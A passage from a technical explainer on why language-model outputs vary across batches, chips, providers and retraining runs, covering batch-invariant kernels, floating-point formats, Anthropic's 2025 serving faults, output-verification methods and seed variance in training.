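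This shows that the fix works, but it does not by itself settle the dispute about the cause, because replacing the kernels would also have removed any atomic adds in the old ones. Cankaya's tests are better evidence about the cause because they left the software unchanged.

The fix made the server slower. In the lab's speed test, a smaller Qwen3 model wrote 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens in 26 seconds with standard software. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, or 62% longer than the standard software. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's version. In one of its tests, 50 trials with standard settings gave 18 different outputs, while 50 trials in deterministic mode all gave the same output.

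A single request that needs a deterministic answer can slow down every other request in its batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together in SGLang and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to about 415. Their own system generates tokens quickly with ordinary kernels, then rechecks that one request's recent tokens in a batch of fixed size and regenerates everything after a mismatch. It reached 911 tokens per second.

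Other researchers also try to keep the fast kernels. Zhao and colleagues found that most standard kernels give a request the same result anywhere in a batch, as long as the batch size doesn't change. Their system reads each prompt separately, then pads the batch to a fixed size with dummy entries while it writes the replies. Xin and colleagues instead fix the few values that determine which kernel the server uses. In their tests this added 4–17% to the time per token, while the deterministic modes built into serving software took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as standard settings. Some of those tests overloaded the server, which inflates the largest ratios. In research systems, the slowdown from determinism has fallen well below the lab's 62%.

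### What serving software offers in late 2026

Both of the main free programs for serving models have a deterministic mode, which the operator has to switch on. vLLM is one of these programs, and its manual page, *Batch Invariance*, describes the mode as a beta version. The mode runs on recent Nvidia GPUs and some AMD and Intel chips, and the page lists the models that vLLM's developers have checked.

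A team should still test the mode on its own model. Qin and colleagues compared logits bit for bit while varying the batch, the chunks and the reuse of stored results. vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons on Meta's Llama 3.1, which is on vLLM's list. On Google's Gemma 3, which is not on the list, the modes of vLLM and SGLang passed 27% to 57% of the comparisons, depending on the settings, though many of the mismatches would not have changed the text. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes trouble that vLLM's own developers had with a conventional test, which checks whether two ways of running a model give equal outputs. The test failed intermittently on one type of GPU even with batch invariance switched on.

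Companies that serve their own models can build determinism in from the start. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using batch-invariant kernels throughout the model's training and serving, with "minimal performance overhead". Customers of a hosted model depend on what the provider promises. Cohere's *Predictable Outputs* says that repeating a request with the same seed will return the same tokens, but warns that model updates may invalidate the seed. Image generators' outputs can also vary with the batch, and according to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), nobody had evaluated an equivalent fix for them.

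### Whether determinism is worth having

The strongest argument for determinism is that it helps with debugging. If a chatbot always gives the same reply to the same input, and its replies change after an engineer edits only the serving code, the edit caused the change. When replies also vary at random, the engineer may dismiss a real fault as normal variation. Thinking Machines Lab criticises the attitude that a little more randomness does no harm because models are "already 'probabilistic'".

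Auditors would benefit too. Cankaya is interested in checking whether an AI company has run the computations it reports, for example under an international agreement. If an inspector can expect only roughly the same numbers, the company can hide unreported work in the discrepancies, whereas any difference is evidence of a false report when the inspector can reproduce every bit. The inspector can do this without batch-invariant kernels if the company records the batch size at each step, by rerunning the computation with that size. A developer trying to reproduce a strange reply could use the same method.

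A third use is in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The training calculation depends on the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. Usually one program runs the model to write the answers and another recomputes the probabilities. Because the two programs round differently, the answers come from a model that is numerically slightly different from the one being trained, but the calculation treats them as if they came from the same model.

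This mismatch can ruin a training run. In one of Xin and colleagues' experiments, the average reward with standard software fell from 0.733 to 0.436 in about 200 steps. When the two programs' outputs matched bit for bit, it rose to 0.843. The researchers chose a training recipe prone to collapse, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is. Thinking Machines Lab found that a standard statistical correction for the mismatch kept its own training run stable without exact agreement.

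Joshi and colleagues take the opposite view, that "deterministic inference kills". They argue that a language model assigns probabilities to many possible replies, so checking only one fixed reply to each question hides most of the model's behaviour, including rare and dangerous failures. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's sampled replies to a question contain harmful advice. A test at temperature 0 will probably never reveal this, however often the tester repeats the question. A test that samples 300 replies has about a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful reply (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

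That is a good argument against testing only at temperature 0, but not against determinism, because a deterministic server can still sample. A tester can send the question with 300 different seeds, see the spread of replies, and then reuse the seed of any harmful reply to reproduce it exactly. In its deterministic mode, SGLang uses the seed 42 unless the user supplies another, so a tester who forgets to vary the seed would see the same reply 300 times. Joshi and colleagues also warn that determinism helps attackers, since a prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards once will do so every time.

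Others think many uses of models don't need determinism. Gond and colleagues would reserve it for evaluations, safety audits and regression tests, and let creative writing vary. The software engineer Steven Sklar once saw varying output as a fundamental objection to writing software with AI, but in *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (sklar.rocks, 2026) he argues that only the result has to be exact. That argument works for programs, which unit tests can check, but is less useful for a long reply to a customer.

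Repeatability does not measure correctness. Qin and colleagues imagine a serving program that returns zero for every logit and always picks the same token. The program is deterministic but useless. A more realistic example is a chatbot that tells every customer with a disputed bill to call the same disconnected phone number. It has no answer noise, and its accuracy is 0%. Another chatbot might word every reply differently but always give the right number. A test that only compared repeated replies would pass the first chatbot and fail the second.

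## Why outputs change with the hardware

Batch-invariant kernels make replies repeatable on one type of chip. If a company runs the same weights and prompt on another type, the logits usually differ in their last digits, and the reply may differ too. Some companies use several types at once, as Anthropic does in serving its Claude models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Differences in output between chips often come from harmless rounding, but they can also come from a fault, so a tester needs to determine the cause.

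### Number formats

The size of a rounding error depends on how many digits the computer keeps. A floating-point format uses one bit for the sign and divides the rest between an exponent, which sets the scale, and a fraction, which holds the digits. Three formats are common in language models:

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Gap to the next number above 1 | 1.00012 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
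| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 1.00012004 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 1 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | 1 |

BF16 covers about the same range as FP32, but its numbers are 65,536 times further apart. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate the effect by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders. In BF16:

- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
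- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027: the first sum, 1.0016, rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

FP32 gives 1.0043 in both orders. It still rounds, but the errors are far smaller.

### Kernels, tensor cores and multiple chips

Software libraries contain many kernels for the same matrix multiplication and pick one based on the chip and matrix size. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic search for the fastest kernel on three Nvidia GPUs with different designs, the A100, L40S and H100. Given the same candidates each time, the search chose the same kernel on all three GPUs for only 3 of 9 matrix sizes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the fastest kernel found for one size, because two candidates were almost equally fast.

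That choice can change the order of addition. One common rule splits each sum into enough pieces to keep all the cores busy. For one multiplication, it split each sum into 2 pieces on the A100, 8 on the L40S and 16 on the H100, because the chips have different numbers of cores.

The chips also do the arithmetic differently. A GPU's ordinary cores follow a public standard, IEEE 754, that specifies the result of each operation to the last bit. But most of the work in a language model runs on tensor cores, special units for multiplying small matrices, and Nvidia does not document how these round in the middle of a sum. Researchers have found by experiment that tensor cores cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value, and that the details vary between generations. When Cooper and colleagues ran nine multiplications on tensor cores, the A100 and L40S, which use the same tensor-core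 instruction, matched on all nine, but the H100 differed from both every time.

A calculation may run on tensor cores even when the programmer asks for FP32. Tensor cores typically shorten each input to a format called TF32, which has a 10-bit fraction. The machine learning library PyTorch has a setting to prevent this, but in Cooper and colleagues' tests it had no effect on kernels written in the GPU language Triton. The researchers had to specify the precision separately for each multiplication.

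Large models often don't fit on one chip, so companies divide each multiplication among several. A sum of 8,192 products might become two partial sums of 4,096, or four of 2,048, which the chips then add together. This also changes the order of the additions. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two.

### When a token flips

With greedy decoding, rounding changes the chosen token only if it shifts the two highest logits relative to each other by more than the gap between them. Yuan and colleagues report a model that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up. In another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have".

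The two most likely tokens are rarely close enough for a change of hardware to swap them. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between their logits at 2.6 million positions in text from three models. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, and even at a gap of 4 the top token is about 55 times as likely as the runner-up (e⁴). But about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1, and changing GPUs in BF16 typically moved the gap by 0.06. By a rough calculation from their figures, the top token would change at 0.2% to 0.5% of positions.

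Suppose, as before, that each decision independently has a chance of only 0.1%. The chance of at least one flip in L decisions is then 1 − 0.999ᴸ:

| Decisions | Example | Chance of at least one flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A classifier's verdict on one email | 0.1% |
| 50 | A reply of two or three sentences | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | A long chain of reasoning | 99.995% |

Moving a classifier to another chip rarely changes its output, because it makes only one decision per input. A model that reasons at length before answering makes thousands of decisions, so it will almost certainly write something different on another chip. The formula assumes that flips are independent, which they are not, but it works reasonably well. When Cooper and colleagues compared predictions of this type with measurements, the median prediction was 1.5 times the measured rate.

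More precise arithmetic makes flips rarer but doesn't eliminate them. The share of positions with a gap below some small value is roughly proportional to that value, so errors a tenth as large cause about a tenth as many flips. If the chance of a flip per decision fell from 0.1% to 0.001%, the probability of at least one flip in 10,000 decisions would still be 9.5%.

In BF16, replies from different GPUs first diverged after an average of 65 to 208 tokens, depending on the model and the test. As in Xin and colleagues' test with different batch sizes, the text can change while the final answer stays the same.

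### How far scores move

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used greedy decoding throughout and tried 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, for two of the models.

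| Model and test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

AIME'24, a maths competition, has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems. If all 30 answers were independent coin tosses, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points, so the measured value is about as high as independent variation could produce. It is also a rough estimate, because it comes from only 12 configurations. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's score varied by about one point.

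The DeepSeek model varied more than the Qwen model because it reasons at length before answering. In BF16, the length of its AIME'24 answers had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across configurations, compared with 211 for the Qwen model. Researchers trying to make reasoning shorter could therefore mistake the effect of changing GPUs for an improvement.

Averaging many sampled answers also reduces the variation. With scores averaged over 64 answers to each AIME'24 problem, the DeepSeek model's standard deviation across six configurations was 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32, so FP32 had no advantage there. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers and reporting error bars, or using FP32 if resources allow only one greedy run.

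FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. LayerCast is a compromise that stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. In BF16, the DeepSeek model's text differed between configurations on more than 90% of the MATH500 problems. LayerCast reduced that to less than 3.4%, while using 34% less memory than full FP32.

### Using the same order on every chip

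LayerCast makes the rounding errors smaller, but each chip still adds numbers in its own order. ReproFuse, which Cooper and colleagues published in September 2026, keeps the order the same on every chip. It uses only the GPU's ordinary cores, whose results the IEEE standard specifies. It chooses kernels by matrix size, not by chip, and always adds the pieces of a split sum in the same sequence.

In tests of seven multiplications on the A100, L40S and H100 GPUs, ReproFuse produced identical bits on all three every time, while LayerCast never did. With ordinary BF16, between 31% and 100% of the replies to test problems differed between at least two GPUs, depending on the model and the test. LayerCast reduced this to at most 0.51%. With ReproFuse, one reply to one of the 1,319 GSM8K problems differed, but its final answer was the same.

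ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, mainly because it reads the weights from memory in BF16, which halves the data. However, because it avoids tensor cores, its multiplications typically took 2.4 times as long as TF32 ones when the model was generating text, and 5.6 times as long when it was processing a prompt.

The guarantee covers only the linear layers, where the model multiplies by its weights. The one difference on GSM8K came from the attention kernel on the H100, which ReproFuse does not control. The gap between the top two logits was identical to the last bit on the A100 and L40S at 98.4% of positions, but the H100 matched them at only 9.6%. All three chips come from Nvidia, and each test used a single GPU, so splitting a model over several chips or using another manufacturer's chip could still change the results.

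Their experiments also produced differences unrelated to arithmetic. The standard prompt format for Meta's Llama 3.2 includes the current date. When a set of tests ran past midnight, later runs received a different prompt, and up to 37.6% of the replies differed between GPUs in tests that otherwise showed no differences. The researchers then fixed the date for all their tests. Programmers who write unit tests usually avoid the same problem by supplying a fixed date in the arrange step. Checking that both chips received exactly the same tokens rules out this cause before anyone attributes a different reply to the hardware.

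### Rounding or a fault

Rounding usually swaps one plausible token for another, which makes some answers better and others worse but leaves average quality roughly the same. A fault makes the output systematically different from what the weights should produce. A customer who sends only a few prompts may not be able to tell rounding from a fault, since in both cases a prompt can work once and fail the next time.

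Anthropic's 2025 postmortem describes three faults that overlapped in August and September of that year:

| Fault | Began | What it did | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Sent some requests to servers set up for texts of up to a million tokens | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong settings on TPU servers | 25 August | Sometimes gave rare tokens a high probability, such as Thai characters in an English reply | No figure given |
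| Compiler error on TPUs | Late August | Sometimes dropped the most probable token | No figure given |

A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread requests over its servers made the routing error worse. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server. The error affected a far smaller share of requests on other companies' platforms, with a peak of 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

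The compiler error began with number formats. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a chip, and this one rearranged the calculation to make it faster:

1. Anthropic's models computed the probabilities of the next token in BF16. The TPU's processor works in FP32, so the compiler converted some of the operations to FP32 to save time.
2. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token were now working at different precisions, and sometimes they disagreed. The top token could then vanish from the list of candidates. As a simplified example, suppose its probability is 0.501, which BF16 rounds to 0.5. If one operation sets the cut-off at 0.501 and another compares 0.5 with it, the best token fails the test.
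3. Engineers noticed this at temperature 0 in December 2024 and added a workaround.
4. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another error. A fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens could go badly wrong, though only at some batch sizes and with some model set-ups.

The last error depended on which operations ran before and after the routine, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a unit test on a programmer's computer would have passed. Anthropic reversed the change, switched to an exact version of the routine, and moved some more operations to FP32.

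Anthropic had tested its releases with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trials on small groups of users. It gives several reasons why these tests missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token didn't always lead to a wrong answer. The evaluations were also noisy, symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

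A 500-question benchmark would have had trouble detecting the routing error at first, when it affected 0.8% of requests. Even if all of those requests had failed, the score would have fallen by at most 0.8 points, well within the test's interval of ±2.6 points. A narrower check can detect some errors more easily. Anthropic added one for unexpected characters, such as Thai script in an answer to an English question. It works much like a unit test because such output is nearly always wrong. Anthropic also developed evaluations that better separate working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the servers that customers use.

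### Testing whether a deviation is normal

*DiFR*, from November 2025, describes a more direct way to tell a fault from rounding. The tester runs the provider's whole reply through a trusted copy of the model, which calculates in one pass the token it would have produced at each position. The method then measures how close each token in the reply came to being the correct choice.

The method also works for sampled replies if the tester knows the seed. Serving software such as vLLM samples by adding a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. The seed fixes those random numbers, so the trusted copy can add the same ones. The score for each token the provider returned is the trusted copy's highest total minus its total for that token. If both chose the same token, the score is 0.

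For example, suppose the trusted copy's totals are 12.31 for "have" and 12.29 for "know". A provider that returns "know" gets a score of 0.02, which rounding can easily explain. A provider that returns a token with a total of 7 would get a score of 5.31, which rounding would very rarely produce.

One token is weak evidence, so the tester averages the scores over hundreds or thousands of tokens. To establish a normal range for these scores, the researchers ran the same model on A100 and H200 GPUs, alone and in groups of four. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The researchers used the spread of scores from these set-ups as the normal range and flagged only averages above it.

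Providers can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. With 300 tokens, the test distinguished 4-bit weights from the normal 16-bit ones almost perfectly. It needed from about 1,000 to several thousand tokens to detect subtler quantization, such as storing the model's record of earlier text in 8 bits.

Allowing more types of hardware widens the normal range, so small faults can go undetected. On one Qwen3 model, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the normal range included both types of GPU. It also missed a simulated bug that picked at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. A version of the score that counted only the rarest, largest deviations caught the bug.

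Someone also has to decide which deviations count as normal. For the same Qwen3 model, a respected alternative program for running models produced deviations about as large as those from deliberate compression, and the researchers left it out of the normal range. A buyer who was happy with that program would have included it. The method also requires the model's weights, so customers of a closed model can't use it.

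### One model at several providers

Anyone can download the weights of an open model and sell access to it, so testers can compare the same model across companies. *DiFR* checked five companies that served Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's outputs were close to those of the 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three deviated more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt format, so their models received slightly different input. That probably explains much of their deviation, and their models may have been just as good.

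Scores can differ much more across providers. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports tests of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on a maths competition. Six providers had a median score of 93.3% over 32 runs, while Microsoft's Azure had 80% and CompactifAI, which sells compressed models, had 36.7%. Microsoft traced its low score to an old version of vLLM that ignored the setting for how long the model should reason. After Microsoft updated vLLM, Azure also reached 93.3%.

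Epoch AI, a research organisation, found late in 2025 that the choice of provider caused more variation in open models' scores than any other factor it examined. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, the new model GLM-4.6 scored from around 80% to below 40% across 15 providers, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, which Epoch AI counted as failures. Others cut answers short or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. Splitting a model over GPUs in different ways had a small but measurable effect. Most of the gap between providers therefore seems to come from software and settings rather than chips.

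Gaps between providers remained in late 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compared 15 of them with a reference version of the same model on a mix of three tests. Ten scored between 97% and 104% of the reference. The lowest were Together AI at 81% and Google Vertex at 78%. Amazon, near the bottom in 2025, scored highest, at 104%. All the providers should be running the same weights, so a score above 100% is probably due to chance and gives an idea of how noisy the comparison is.

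Willison notes that checking a provider would be easy if models were reliably deterministic, because the developer could publish test cases with exact answers. Because models aren't, developers publish benchmarks. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* presents a set of tests from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. Moonshot had investigated complaints about low scores and found that many came from wrong sampling settings. Its tests therefore first check that the provider enforces the right settings, then run benchmarks. Some of these require long maths answers, which reveal faults that short answers would miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

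### Memory and processor limits in agent tests

Hardware can also determine whether an AI agent succeeds at a test, because the agent writes programs, installs software and runs tests using the memory and processors of a computer that the tester supplies. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends memory and processing power for each task. The company ran the same Claude model on the same tasks with six different limits on these resources, three of which are shown here.

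| Limit | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | within chance |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

At the strictest setting, the system stopped a task as soon as it used more memory than recommended. Tripling the limit prevented most of these crashes but barely affected the score, because the agent would usually have failed those tasks anyway. When the limit was raised further, the score rose faster than the crashes fell, because the agent could now use methods that needed a lot of memory.

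On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing many standard data tools. If memory is tightly limited, they run out before writing any of the solution, while a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can succeed. Either a strict or a generous limit is reasonable, but the strict one favours agents that write economical programs, while the generous one tests how well they use the resources available.

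The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because the service that ran the model was slower when busy, but it did not measure this.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify two amounts of computing resources for each task, one that the system guarantees and a higher one at which it stops the task. The two should be close enough that the score is about the same at either. Anthropic also advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on such benchmarks unless the set-ups are documented and match.

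## Why retraining gives a different model

Retraining changes a model's weights, whereas changing the chip or the batch size can alter its output even though the weights stay the same. If a company trains its phishing filter twice with the same code and the same labelled emails, it will usually get two filters that disagree about some emails.

A score of 90% can therefore support two claims: that these weights score 90%, and that this training method produces models that score 90%. A tester can check the first more precisely by adding test emails. Adding emails does little to check the second, which requires training more filters, because each trained filter is a single sample of what the method produces.

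Compiling the same source code twice may give files with different timestamps, but the two programs should behave identically, so a unit test result for one holds for the other. *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models* (2022) contrasts such rule-based software with machine learning models, whose training is partly random.

### What varies between runs

Most of the randomness is deliberate:

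- **Initial weights.** Neurons that started with identical weights would receive identical adjustments and learn the same thing, so the program starts them at different random values.
- **Data order.** The program shuffles the examples and adjusts the weights after each small batch.
- **Random omissions.** A technique called dropout sets some neurons' outputs to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on a few of them.

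A seed fixes all of these choices but not rounding, which can still differ between runs if the kernels add numbers in a different order.

A rounding difference matters more in training than in use, because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. A difference in one weight therefore influences every later adjustment, whereas a rounding difference that occurs while a chatbot answers a question affects only that answer.

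In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) isolated this process in image classifiers. They removed all randomness from training, copied a network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both copies on the same examples in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to send the copies to different solutions. Blending the weights of two similar solutions gives a network that works about as well as either, but blends of these copies did much worse. The same changes had far less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training. Networks already trained on other data were generally more stable when trained further, although some language models became less stable the longer that earlier training had lasted.

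### Two early measurements

*Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) reports 2,304 training runs of six image networks. Each set of 16 runs used the same data, software and type of chip. In some sets every run had its own seeds, while in others all 16 runs used the same seeds, so that only the kernels and similar software effects could vary. For three of the networks, the table gives the largest gap in accuracy between the best and worst runs in a set.

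| Network | Parameters | Seeds vary | Seeds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 | 7,206 | 10.8 points | 0.1 points |
| ResNet56 | 857,706 | 2.1 points | 1.9 points |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 2.8 points | 2.9 points |

Fixing the seeds nearly eliminated the gap for the smallest network but made little difference for the largest. There, rounding and similar effects were enough to produce the usual gap, which is consistent with small differences growing during training. In a fourth network, LeNet5, four of 16 runs with varying seeds barely learned anything and scored below 20%, while the best reached 99%.

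Accuracy on slices of the test set varied more between runs than average accuracy did. In one set of WRN-28-10 runs with fixed seeds, accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. The test set had only 21 camel pictures, so the models classified between 8 and 19 of them correctly, and the range would probably be narrower with more pictures.

Of 901 researchers and practitioners who answered a survey, 83.8% did not know or were not sure that training runs with fixed seeds could differ. The survey team also examined 225 recent papers that involved training and testing models, and estimated that only about a fifth used repeated training runs.

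Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared sources of variation on five tasks, varying one source at a time over 200 runs. The largest source was the choice of data, which they varied by repeatedly drawing a new training set from the examples and testing on the ones left out. Initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance. Data order and the automated search for good training settings, such as the size of each weight adjustment, each contributed about as much as initial weights.

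The total variation was about as large as the typical improvement a new method reported over the previous best, so some published improvements may have come from lucky runs.

These sources of variation don't add up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a language model with 300 million parameters five times under each of three conditions and measured its loss, the prediction error that training is designed to reduce. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources were independent and their effects added up, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but the result fits the pattern in the table above, where one small source produced nearly the full spread.

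### Evidence from language models

Retraining a language model from scratch with a different random seed often gives a similar average score. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 training runs, ten at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two of the largest models, whose error had spiked during training. Individual answers varied more. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, runs of the same size scored only about 0.5.

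An average can also hide an effect that varies between seeds on one test. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a model learns better if it first trains on artificial symbol sequences. Without this stage, three seeds gave average scores of 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5%, and adding it raised the average by 1.7 to 1.9 points. On a grammar test, however, its effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. A researcher who trained with only one seed could have concluded that this stage harmed grammar or that it helped, depending on the seed.

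In small models, the random seed can determine whether a skill appears at all. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models from ten seeds at each size on continuing a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to do it, while all ten succeeded at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. When results split like this, an average over runs can mislead. If half the runs score 100% and half score 0%, the average is 50%, but no model scores close to that.

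Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, can produce different models from the same data and recipe. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks comparing recipes and built five more training datasets to improve a disappointing score. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than any effect of data or recipe that they had measured.

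The first run's weights scored 76.2%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points from the choice of questions. The method averaged 73.8% over three runs, and variation between runs alone gives that average a standard error of about 2.5 points. The researchers calculated that they would need about 11 runs of each version to reliably detect the largest effect they had seen, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, but they couldn't afford either number of runs.

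The low score came partly from formatting. In the low-scoring run, 41% of answers lacked the final line that the prompt asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. All three models reasoned in Greek, so the training achieved its main purpose each time, even though accuracy varied.

Some fine-tuning methods give more consistent results. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% for three separate reinforcement learning runs of a model with 35 billion parameters. All three runs started from the same fine-tuned model, so the differences reflect only the last stage of training.

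### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training method underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. Those models may behave very differently on other inputs, which is a more serious problem than the noise that retraining adds to scores.

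In the toy phishing filter, for example, a misleading link added 2.5 to an email's score and the word "urgent" added 1. Suppose every labelled email has both features or neither. Then only the sum of the two weights, 3.5, affects the results. Training adjusts both weights by the same amount at each step, so any difference between their starting values remains at the end.

| | Starting weights (link, "urgent") | Final weights | Stranger's email with both | Stranger's email with misleading link only |
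|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1, −1 | 2.75, 0.75 | 82%, quarantined | 68%, quarantined |
| Run 2 | −1, 1 | 0.75, 2.75 | 82%, quarantined | 22%, delivered |

The two filters give the same probability for each email in the test set, and testing them on a million more emails of the same kind would not reveal a difference. If attackers stop writing "urgent", only the first filter will still catch their emails.

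D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times with different random seeds. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on the usual test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of those images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A run's score on the normal images barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones, so choosing the run with the best test score would not reliably give a model that works well on pixelated images.

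The fall in average accuracy and the increase in spread are separate problems. A fall that affects every run comes from a defect in the method or its data. The researchers mention a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink is a useful cue in those photographs whatever the seed, so retraining with a new one won't help. Underspecification shows up as differences between runs, because the training data don't determine which of several solutions the method will find.

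The same researchers trained ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease, varying only the random starting values for fine-tuning. The versions' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but a statistical test indicated that the small sample was unlikely to explain the difference. A clinic that used this camera could therefore get a better or worse diagnostic tool depending on the random starting values.

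### Why this is more than noise

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) gives strong evidence that much of the variation between runs is noise. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points on the test set. When he split the test set in half, the runs in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so nearly all of their advantage came from luck with particular images. He estimates that the standard deviation between runs would be 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images.

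That result does not hold for different kinds of images. Jordan trained another classifier 1,000 times on ImageNet and again estimated how much the runs would still differ with unlimited test images. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object, so some runs were better at sketches even though all were almost equally good at photographs.

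A team can reduce noise by testing on more examples, but adding photographs will not show which model is better at sketches. To find out, the team must first realise that sketches matter and then test on them.

### If a company ships only one model

For the first claim, it is irrelevant that other training runs would have given different weights, because the company ships only one set. If it has tested those exact weights on inputs like its customers', another run's lower score does not make the shipped model any worse.

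The argument fails when the company retrains regularly. A phishing filter needs new examples as attackers change their methods, and each retraining replaces the weights that the company tested. Individual verdicts can change even if average accuracy stays the same. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned a language model five times, each with a different random seed. On one set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85% and barely varied between runs, but two runs typically disagreed on about 5% of the questions. A filter that changed this much after retraining would reverse about 500 verdicts on 10,000 emails.

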